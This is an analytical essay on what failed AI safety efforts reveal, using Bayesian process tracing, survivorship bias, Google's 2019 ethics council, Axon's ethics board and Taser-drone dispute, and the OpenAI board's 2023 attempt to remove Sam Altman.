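# Failed and abandoned AI safety efforts as evidence about what works

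## How a failed effort can serve as evidence

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. The best-known technical branch is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The rest of the work concerns institutions, including who can hold back a model's release, which promises bind a company, and what the law requires. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

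Since 2019, many of these efforts have ended early. Companies have closed ethics boards and safety teams and dropped public promises. One company's board tried to remove its chief executive and failed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive, and research groups have shut down or changed course.

Failed and abandoned safety efforts deserve study partly because better evidence is scarce. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) modelled how regulators might pace AI development and had to treat the productivity of safety research as an unknown, because nobody has measured it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.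 Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out which risks they test for and which safeguards they will apply. But most risk management is still voluntary, and a company can end a voluntary measure on its own.

Many of the disputes are about compute, the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. Customers, capability research and safety research all use the same chips, so a company that promises compute to a safety team is promising something its other departments want. In Gan's numerical scenario, a lab running at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety.

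### What "failed" can mean

People use the one word for four different situations, and each supports a different lesson.

A failed effort counts directly against the idea behind it only if its staff had the resources the plan called for and carried the plan out, and it still did not do what they hoped. Other efforts were announced but never given the resources or the chance to work. Medical researchers call these two cases intervention failure and implementation failure, and they have found that the distinction can be hard to apply.

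Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, examined a British trial of a new way of caring for patients with three or more long-term illnesses. General practices were supposed to give each patient two comprehensive reviews during the trial. Quality of life did not improve. Without knowing that result, Mann and colleagues checked what care patients had received. Only 49 percent had both reviews, and another 30 percent had part of what was planned, so the trial tested a weaker intervention than intended. When reviews took place, however, staff delivered more than 90 percent of the components. Some of the shortfall came from the design itself, including too little training in planning care around the patient's own concerns. Mann and colleagues concluded that implementation failure and intervention failure had both contributed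 to the result.

The same reasoning applies to a safety team that never got the resources it was promised. Its end is evidence about the promise and the people who could have kept it, but weak evidence about whether the research plan was sound. The line between a flawed plan and poor execution is blurred here too. If a plan depends on a company giving scarce chips to a team with no power to claim them, that dependence is a weakness of the plan, and its defenders cannot blame every disappointment on poor execution.

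Some efforts end although they are working. ClinicalTrials.gov, an American public register, records why clinical trials stop, which gives an idea of how weakly an effort's ending can be related to its merit. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) classified 28,561 trials that stopped early. Of these, 7.6 percent stopped because of negative results, such as a drug that did not seem to help, 3.4 percent because of safety problems, and 36.7 percent because they had not enrolled enough patients. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* (Rivera, Bantayan and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 2,202 heart trials that ended early, 262 closed on a sponsor's or business decision and 48 stopped because the treatment had already shown a benefit.

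AI safety has no comparable register, so nobody can say whether its proportions are similar. But if an effort was working when it ended, the lesson is about power and incentives. The effort may have been well designed but lacked protection from people who wanted to end it.

The recorded reason for stopping a trial may not be the full explanation. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials stopped for low enrolment had unusually weak genetic evidence supporting their drugs. This surprised them because recruiting patients has no obvious connection with biology. Trials halted by the COVID-19 pandemic showed no such pattern. They guess that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug but recorded low enrolment as the reason. Similarly, Rivera and colleagues found that of the 262 heart trials officially closed on a sponsor's or business decision, 173 had enrolled less than 80 percent of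 their target number of patients.

Finally, an effort may be absorbed, meaning that it ends as a separate body but its work continues elsewhere. Scholars of government have long disagreed about whether this counts as an ending. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviews studies of how public bodies end. Some scholars count a body as terminated only if it ceases to exist in any form, while others also count mergers and even name changes. Under the broader definition, the Dutch air traffic service could "end" in 1998 by changing its name, even though its work continued as before. In one of the studies, 58 percent of public bodies ended within 23 years. In another, which used a different definition and a different sample, 71 percent did.

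A safety team described as "absorbed" has in effect been closed if only its stated mission moved elsewhere. If its people, compute and authority moved too, the change was a reorganisation and is almost no evidence against the team's work.

### Counterfactuals and likelihood ratios

An effort that ran exactly as planned may still have made no difference. Judging its effect requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose a safety team objects to a launch and the company postpones it by two months. The team gained two months if the launch would otherwise have gone ahead, but it changed nothing if the engineers needed that time anyway to fix faults in the product. The same comparison is needed when an effort ends, because closing a team does less damage if other people would have done its work anyway.

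The British medical trial could compare 16 practices that adopted the new reviews with 17 that carried on as usual, but nobody can rerun a company's history without its safety team. A briefing paper on this problem, described on BetterEvaluation, an online resource for evaluators, recommends checking whether a clearly defined process of change took place and adjusting one's confidence as evidence comes in. Political scientists call the general method process tracing. They compare rival explanations of a single case by asking which one makes the evidence least surprising. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to do this with probabilities.

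The following example is invented. A company dissolves its safety team. One explanation is that the company cares less about safety than it used to, and the other is a routine reorganisation. A reader starts at even odds, 50 percent for each. Suppose the probability of a dissolution is 0.6 if the company cares less and 0.3 if it is merely reorganising. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another, here 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, tells the reader to multiply:

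new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1 × 2 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of two thirds, so the reader moves from 50 to 67 percent confidence that the company cares less about safety. The reader then learns that the company had also withheld resources from the team. If the probability of that is 0.5 when the company cares less and 0.1 when it is reorganising, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds rise to 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91 percent. Most of the change comes from the withheld resources, because companies dissolve teams for many reasons.

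Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that learning of the dissolution doesn't change the probability of withheld resources. That may well be false. Managers who plan to merge a team in the spring have little reason to give it new chips in the winter, so a routine reorganisation could produce both facts. If the probability of withheld resources is 0.4 instead of 0.1 in reorganisations that dissolve a team, and the other figure stays at 0.5, the ratio drops from 5 to 1.25 and the reader's final probability is 71 percent instead of 91.

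Fairfield and Charman also advise comparing a favoured explanation with concrete rivals rather than with its bare denial. A suspect's glove at a murder scene would be surprising if the real killer was a stranger, but much less so if a bitter former spouse wanted to frame the suspect. "The company does not care less about safety" likewise covers too many possible explanations to have a usable probability. For example, the team's leaders may have resigned, leaving nobody who could run it. Anyone who takes that third explanation seriously has to set new starting odds and recalculate.

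When someone says that a company withheld resources, the evidence is that this person said so. The reader has to ask how probable the statement would be under each explanation, given what the person knew and stood to gain. An angry former employee might describe an ordinary budget decision as withheld resources. A company would probably announce a routine reorganisation whether or not that was the real reason, so its announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change a reader's view.

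The numbers are partly arbitrary, as Fairfield and Charman admit. They suggest measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, as with sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The combined ratio of 10 in the invented example is 10 decibels. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, so 91 percent is far from proof even if one accepts every input. The arithmetic is more useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who disagree about a dissolved team can use it to find out whether they differ on the starting odds or on how often ordinary reorganisations deprive a team of resources before dissolving it.

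### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted. It does the most harm when one wants to understand what made the other cases disappear.

The usual illustration is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who studied damage to American bombers during the Second World War. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, Wald (1980) considers a hypothetical mission of 400 planes. The 359 that return have 202 hits between them, including 78 on the fuselage and 39 on the engines. The engines make up 27 percent of the plane's surface but took only 19 percent of the hits. If enemy fire lands more or less evenly, some engine hits are missing from the count because those planes went down. Wald estimates that a single hit downs the plane with probability 0.39 if it strikes an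 engine and 0.05 if it strikes the fuselage. Armouring the fuselage because the returning planes have more holes there would therefore protect the less vulnerable of the two.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no advice about armour in Wald's memoranda to support the popular story that he corrected the generals and they moved the armour. A later note by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis does confirm that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits.

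Wald also showed in the memoranda that damage to returning planes is not enough to tell where planes are most vulnerable. If all the damage is in one area, the other area may never be hit, or every hit there may be fatal. He needed outside knowledge of where shots land, either from the spread of the guns or from firing dummy bullets. To judge safety efforts, one likewise needs to know which efforts people started, not only which are still running. Missing information about what was started distorts AI safety's own record.

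### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply whether a company or a government ended the effort.

1. What did its founders promise? A precise promise, such as a share of compute or the right to block a release, makes it possible to tell an effort that did not work from one that was not carried out.
2. Who could end it? If the people it was supposed to restrain could also close it, they might have done so however well it was working, and the closure is weak evidence about its merit.
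3. What did it cost when it mattered? A sincere company and an insincere one will both keep a promise that costs nothing. The two behave differently once the promise would delay a product or take chips away from paying customers.
4. What does each side say? People who leave and the employers they leave both have reasons to shade their accounts. Details that both accept, and admissions that embarrass the speaker, deserve more weight.
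5. What survived? The answer may be a group of researchers in another department, a published method, or a clause that reappears in a later law. It may also be nothing. Where something did survive, the counterfactual still applies, because other people might have produced it anyway.

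## Two outside ethics boards: Google in 2019 and Axon in 2022

An outside ethics board is a panel of outsiders who advise a company on the harm its products might do. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set one up in 2018, and Google announced one in 2019. Both boards were meant to deal with matters such as face recognition, not frontier models, but like any safety body inside a company, they raise the question of how much people can achieve if they can only advise. Neither board had the right to stop a product. Google closed its board after nine days, before the first meeting. Axon's board worked for four years, until most of its members resigned.

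### Google's nine-day council

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to consider hard cases under the AI principles Google had adopted the year before. Its eight members included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Walker did not say whether members would see unreleased products, or whether Google would have to respond to their advice.

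The privacy economist, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days, writing on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for him to work on fairness and inclusion. O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that more than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, whose past comments they described as anti-trans and anti-immigrant. On 4 April Google added a paragraph to the top of Walker's announcement, saying it had become clear that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment". The company said it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions.

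Google did not explain why it closed the whole council when it could have dropped James or defended her appointment. A company that wanted the council only for show would have closed it once it brought bad publicity, but a sincere company might also have closed it after losing one member and facing a staff revolt over another. The closure is therefore weak evidence of whether Google was sincere, and people who followed events closely disagreed about its motives. Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, saw the council as part of a trend he called "ethics-washing", in which companies make a show of ethics to avoid regulation. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to stay on the council, told O'Brien and Lerman, "I just don't think Google is that stupid." She thought Google wanted good advice because it worried about liability.

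MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* quotes outside experts on why the council failed. Several blamed the choice of members. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, compared a council with one ethicist to a legal council with one lawyer, and Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, faulted Google for not telling members whom they would be serving with. Others thought the design would fail whoever the members were. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body that could reject projects. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers change all the time. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any advisory panel blocking what the market demands.

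The complaints about recruitment have good support, because the dispute over members ended the council. The complaints about its powers and timetable may be right, but Google's experience cannot confirm them. The council ended before it gave any advice, so nobody found out whether Google would have listened or whether four meetings were too few.

Google's employees had leverage over the company despite having no formal power. They had already pushed it into dropping a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, and now they had forced it to act again. But their petition asked for the removal of one board member, and Google removed the other six as well.

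### Four years of advice at Axon

The public broadcaster BTPM (2019) reported that Axon created its board after buying two AI companies. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) sets out its terms in far more detail than Google ever gave for its own board. The Axon board's job was to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". It had eleven members at the time, among them technologists, lawyers and people with police backgrounds. They held two full meetings a year, usually over two days, and Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 per full meeting.

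The members also sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers and got detailed answers. In return for this access, they signed non-disclosure agreements, which let them discuss a technology freely once Axon had made it public. Axon accepted a set of operating principles, including a commitment to involve the board at the earliest stages of new products. In 2019 the board described Axon as "fastidious" about keeping to them. Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined to join, some because of the non-disclosure agreements.

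The board's best-known advice concerned face recognition. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and it asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products. Before reopening the question, the board wanted much greater accuracy, equal performance across races, genders and other groups, evidence of real benefits, and an open democratic process in any place that adopted the technology. Axon agreed, according to *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board* from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that did the board's staff work. BTPM reported the decision with the qualification "at least, for now".

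In 2020 the board objected to a feature that let police collect evidence from social media and web pages, partly over privacy and the risk of faked videos. Axon disconnected the feature, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Members later gave the board partial credit for Axon's support for legislation on licence plate readers, which are cameras that record passing cars.

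Axon might have made much the same decision on face recognition without the board. According to the Associated Press story *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, published in the Daily Herald, a backlash from civil liberties advocates and a wider debate about racial injustice helped push Axon and larger technology companies to hold back. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, says it too has refrained from using face recognition for "proactive identification", citing its own ethical principles. The social media feature is better evidence of the board's influence, because a specific objection from the board led to a specific change and there is no sign of outside pressure.

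The public record may also understate what the board did, because non-disclosure agreements required members to keep quiet about any product Axon dropped before announcing it. Outsiders would not see an adviser's most complete success, which is persuading a company to drop a product at the design stage.

### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to mount a Taser on drones or robots. The members studied it for more than a year, The Record reported, and designed a possible pilot. Police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board also drew up safeguards requiring that Axon never release a drone with an autonomous weapon, that officers attempt de-escalation, and that police forces get authorisation from legislators. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even this limited pilot. Members understood that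 Axon might go ahead anyway, and they had begun work on a public report.

Later that month a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for a purpose the board had never evaluated. It wanted to install them in advance in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that could stream live video. Barry Friedman, the law professor who founded the Policing Project and had chaired the board, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which the operating principles required him to do.

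Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance, and that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings. They also wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. That admission makes their explanation more believable, because they had stayed after earlier rejections and so probably did not leave just because of another one. The new factor in June 2022 was that Axon had skipped the consultation it had promised.

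Smith argued that the drone could save lives by incapacitating an attacker within seconds. He compared it to a sprinkler system, which prevents a catastrophe or limits the damage until firefighters arrive. In interviews quoted in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he said he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police at Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour before moving in. He denied that he was exploiting the tragedy and said the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

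To support the idea, Axon later gave its shareholders an estimate that police could have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings, and that drones together with a better handheld Taser might avert up to 72 percent. The company did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked. The figures cover shootings by police, the problem that the narrow pilot addressed, and do not show whether a drone could stop a gunman in a school.

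Smith had the idea before Uvalde. His 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, includes an imagined scene in which a Taser drone stops a shooting at a daycare centre. In his statement on the pause, quoted by Police Magazine, he called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and "a long way off". He meant this as reassurance, but it also supports Friedman's main complaint, that Axon had no reason to bypass the board that week when the device was at least a couple of years away.

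Axon halted the project on the day the nine resigned. Smith said the discussion had given the company a deeper appreciation of the issues, and he regretted that members had left before Axon could hear and address "their technical questions". This is a weak reply about the limited pilot, because the board had spent more than a year on those questions. Axon and the board had indeed not discussed the school plan in detail, which was the members' complaint.

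### What became of Axon's promises

Axon paused the project but never promised to give up the idea. In January 2023 the former board members explained their vote in the Policing Project's *Axon's Project ION* (2023). By April Axon's website again described "less-lethal" equipment for robots as something to explore, though still at an early stage. In July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon said in its 2022–2023 annual report that it had not shipped a Taser drone to any client.

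Axon has since moved much further into drones. In November 2026, it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The two companies are expanding a service that sends drones out as first responders. Selling drones to police does not break the pause on arming them, but the deal gives Axon more of what it would need to end the pause.

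Meanwhile another company, Mithril Defense, has put a version of the school drone into use. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported in July that schools in three states would have its drones for the coming academic year. Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) described the system at Deltona High School in Florida, where remote pilots can send out drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. These drones have human pilots and carry pepper gel rather than Tasers, but they are armed drones in American schools, which the resignations at Axon did not prevent, whatever they achieved at Axon itself.

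Axon has also returned to face recognition. On 2 December 2025 it announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The system compared footage from about 50 officers' body cameras with a watch list of 6,341 people the police had flagged as potentially dangerous and another of 724 people with serious criminal warrants. The officers received no alerts, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called this "early-stage field research" and said it was not a launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that the rules for overseeing it were clearer. He thought Axon would learn from real-world testing which safeguards it needed.

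Smith also wrote that Axon "never stopped working" on the technology during the pause and had continued research in the lab. That is hard to reconcile with a commitment not to develop face-matching products. The two may be compatible, because in 2019 the board had encouraged Axon to work with independent researchers on algorithms that perform equally well for everyone, as long as it did so openly. Axon has not published enough about its lab work to show whether it was research of this kind. Friedman told the Associated Press that the company should disclose its evaluations.

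The trial does poorly against the conditions the board set in 2019. Axon reports better accuracy but acknowledges that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce it more for people with darker skin. The benefits were still unknown, since the trial was supposed to find out what they were. As for democratic process, the civilian Edmonton Police Commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and did not object, but Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. The commissioner's office warned that the police did not have its approval. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment, not obtain permission.

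In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* drew on documents obtained by the Canadian broadcaster CBC to identify Corsight AI as the supplier of the algorithm, which Axon had declined to name. A fault had also stopped all matching for a week. The privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project that month, and the police commission expected a report before any further step. In October, Axon (2026) announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The announcement covers translation, licence scanning and the detection of escalating conflicts, but not face recognition.

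Axon still takes outside advice. In September 2022 it set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents led it in 2023. That year The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon has since released the council's year-end report for 2023. Smith wrote that the Edmonton trial drew on the council's "insights", but he did not say what they were.

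### Advice, a veto and the decision to resign

Axon took the board's advice when it gave up fairly little by doing so. Face recognition worked badly in 2019, and the social media tool was a single feature. Smith says police forces wanted face recognition even then, so Axon gave something up by declining it, but it could return to the technology later and did. The armed drone was different because the chief executive had believed in it for years. These three decisions fit the suspicion that advice works mainly where a company already has strong doubts, but they are too few to establish a rule.

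A veto would have stopped the limited pilot in May 2022. It might not have stopped the announcement in June, because Smith was publicising an idea and had no product to block. He broke a promise to consult the board first, but nobody could enforce it. A company could make that promise binding by contract, with a fixed period for the board to respond before any announcement, and still keep the final decision. Smith would then have had to hear the objections to the school plan before announcing it.

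Smith opposed giving the board governing rights. He argued that he would then have had to appoint more members who shared the company's view of public safety, which would have defeated the purpose of having outside advisers. The objection is serious, because a company can invite its critics more safely when they have no power over it, and a board with a veto might well have had fewer people like Friedman on it. But critics without power have influence only when the company chooses to listen. Legal power doesn't guarantee influence either, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023 when it tried to remove the company's chief executive. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, concluded that ethics boards need law behind them, because law is how society decides "what's forbidden and what's required".

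On the drone, resigning probably achieved more than staying would have. The board had voted against the pilot, pleaded with Axon in private and then criticised the school plan in public, but Smith was still telling the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead. He paused the project on the day the nine resigned. Other critics were also attacking the plan, and Axon gave up little by pausing something years from completion, but the timing suggests that the resignations made a difference that the vote had not.

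The members lost their access to Axon when they resigned. When Axon took up face recognition again, Friedman had to ask for its evaluations through the press, whereas under the old terms he could have asked its engineers. But by the time the members resigned, Axon had shown that it would skip the board when the chief executive was in a hurry, and members who stayed after that would have struggled to make a later threat to leave credible. They could resign as a group only once, and they did so over the drone. Three years later, there was no comparable group inside Axon to hold the company to the conditions of 2019.

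## The OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023

The directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, could dismiss its chief executive, whereas Axon's advisers could only object or resign. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### A board with a duty to the mission

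OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or outdoes people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the company's charter. Most directors were independent, and those directors held no shares. The bylaws let a majority remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat.

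After three departures in 2023, six directors remained: Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank. In sworn testimony from October 2025, partially recorded in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures gave him that majority, but only if he, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all voted together.

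### Five days in November

Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the four signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. On Friday the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit the company that day. According to Lopatto's report from the courtroom for The Verge, Altman testified that he had told the directors their blog post would cause chaos and was "a terrible way to execute it".

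Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The directors negotiated with him but also looked for a way to go on without him. They discussed a merger in which the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision and hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati, who wanted Altman back.

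On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. He later testified that he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

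The board agreed on 21 November to rehire Altman, and he returned the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, as OpenAI (2023) announced in December.

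### What the directors, the lawyers and Altman said

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, accused Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Although the suit was about a different matter, nearly everyone involved in the dismissal testified under oath.

Toner said that no single act had led to Altman's removal. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She said, for example, that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board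 knowing little. She also testified that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he counted as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to her decision. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes the exchange. Three concerned the safety board that was supposed to review new models before release:

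- Altman said this board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model, which the directors came to believe was untrue.
- He did not tell them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the board's review.
- They believed he had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need to review a later version, GPT-4 Turbo.

The other three were the launch of ChatGPT without telling the directors first, Altman's delays in adding an AI safety expert to the board, and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave.

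WilmerHale's findings appear to contradict this. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The two accounts can be reconciled, because a director may stop trusting a chief executive who misreports a safety review without believing that the product is dangerous. But the summary does not mention the safety reviews, so a reader could easily conclude that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal. False information about safety reviews would be a serious safety concern for directors whose job was to oversee a safety mission.

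OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale treated those incidents. McCauley also doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and had known him for a long time. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Parts of the summary favour the old board. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement was accurate and that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", and Taylor told reporters that it had acted in good faith, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. OpenAI had little reason to invent these points, since it had just taken Altman back.

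Altman attributed the dispute to "misunderstandings". He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

### What the testimony settles

The testimony shows that the complaints came from inside OpenAI's leadership. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. But she called her own concerns "completely management related". Sutskever's criticism of Altman is more credible because he owned a large stake in the company, worth about $7 billion when he testified,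 according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His criticism of the board went less against his interests, since it helps OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his lawyers.

The testimony also shows that no one had checked much of the memo. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the colleagues it named, and said doing so "didn't occur to me". He admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through safety review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. McCauley's knowledge of the lawyers' supposed advice came from screenshots too. The directors evidently believed these accusations, but the testimony does not prove all of them.

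The complaint about ChatGPT has better support. Shivon Zilis, a director when it launched, testified that the whole board had been alarmed to get no notice of the launch. She was Musk's witness and his lawyers represented her, but her account agrees with Toner's.

OpenAI's court victory over Musk is no evidence about whether Altman misled his board, because the court did not resolve that question. In May 2026 an advisory jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she dismissed his claims on that ground and that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

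### Why the legal right was not enough

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work for that person. Most employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal put at risk a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The independent directors owned no shares, which protected their judgement from financial pressure but meant that the staff had far more to lose than they did. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the process may also have mattered, and it is impossible to tell from the staff letter how much each motive counted.

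Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. It provided much of OpenAI's compute, and a 2023 agreement gave it rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing the company's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them". The staff could have continued much the same work under Altman at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them. During the talks, an OpenAI executive estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included.

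Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI also weakened the board's last resort, which was to let the company collapse. When executives warned that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and so betray its mission, Toner answered that destroying it could be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true but did not think these qualified. Toner had a point in principle, because anyone who can threaten a company can overrule a board that will never risk it. But with Microsoft's offer open, a collapse would probably have moved the work out of the nonprofit's reach without stopping it. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, because the board gave in first.

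The directors also failed to explain themselves, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a board that would not give details. Murati could have helped explain the decision, since she had supplied much of the evidence, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. In Toner's words, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati, however, said she wanted Altman back because the board had not followed a process people could trust and OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

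### Was the decision simply handled badly?

On this reading, the board had adequate powers but the directors used them badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had seriously misjudged employees, expecting them not to feel strongly either way. The directors also appointed Murati without securing her public support, although Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The directors could have hired outside investigators first, found witnesses willing to speak openly and prepared an explanation with examples.

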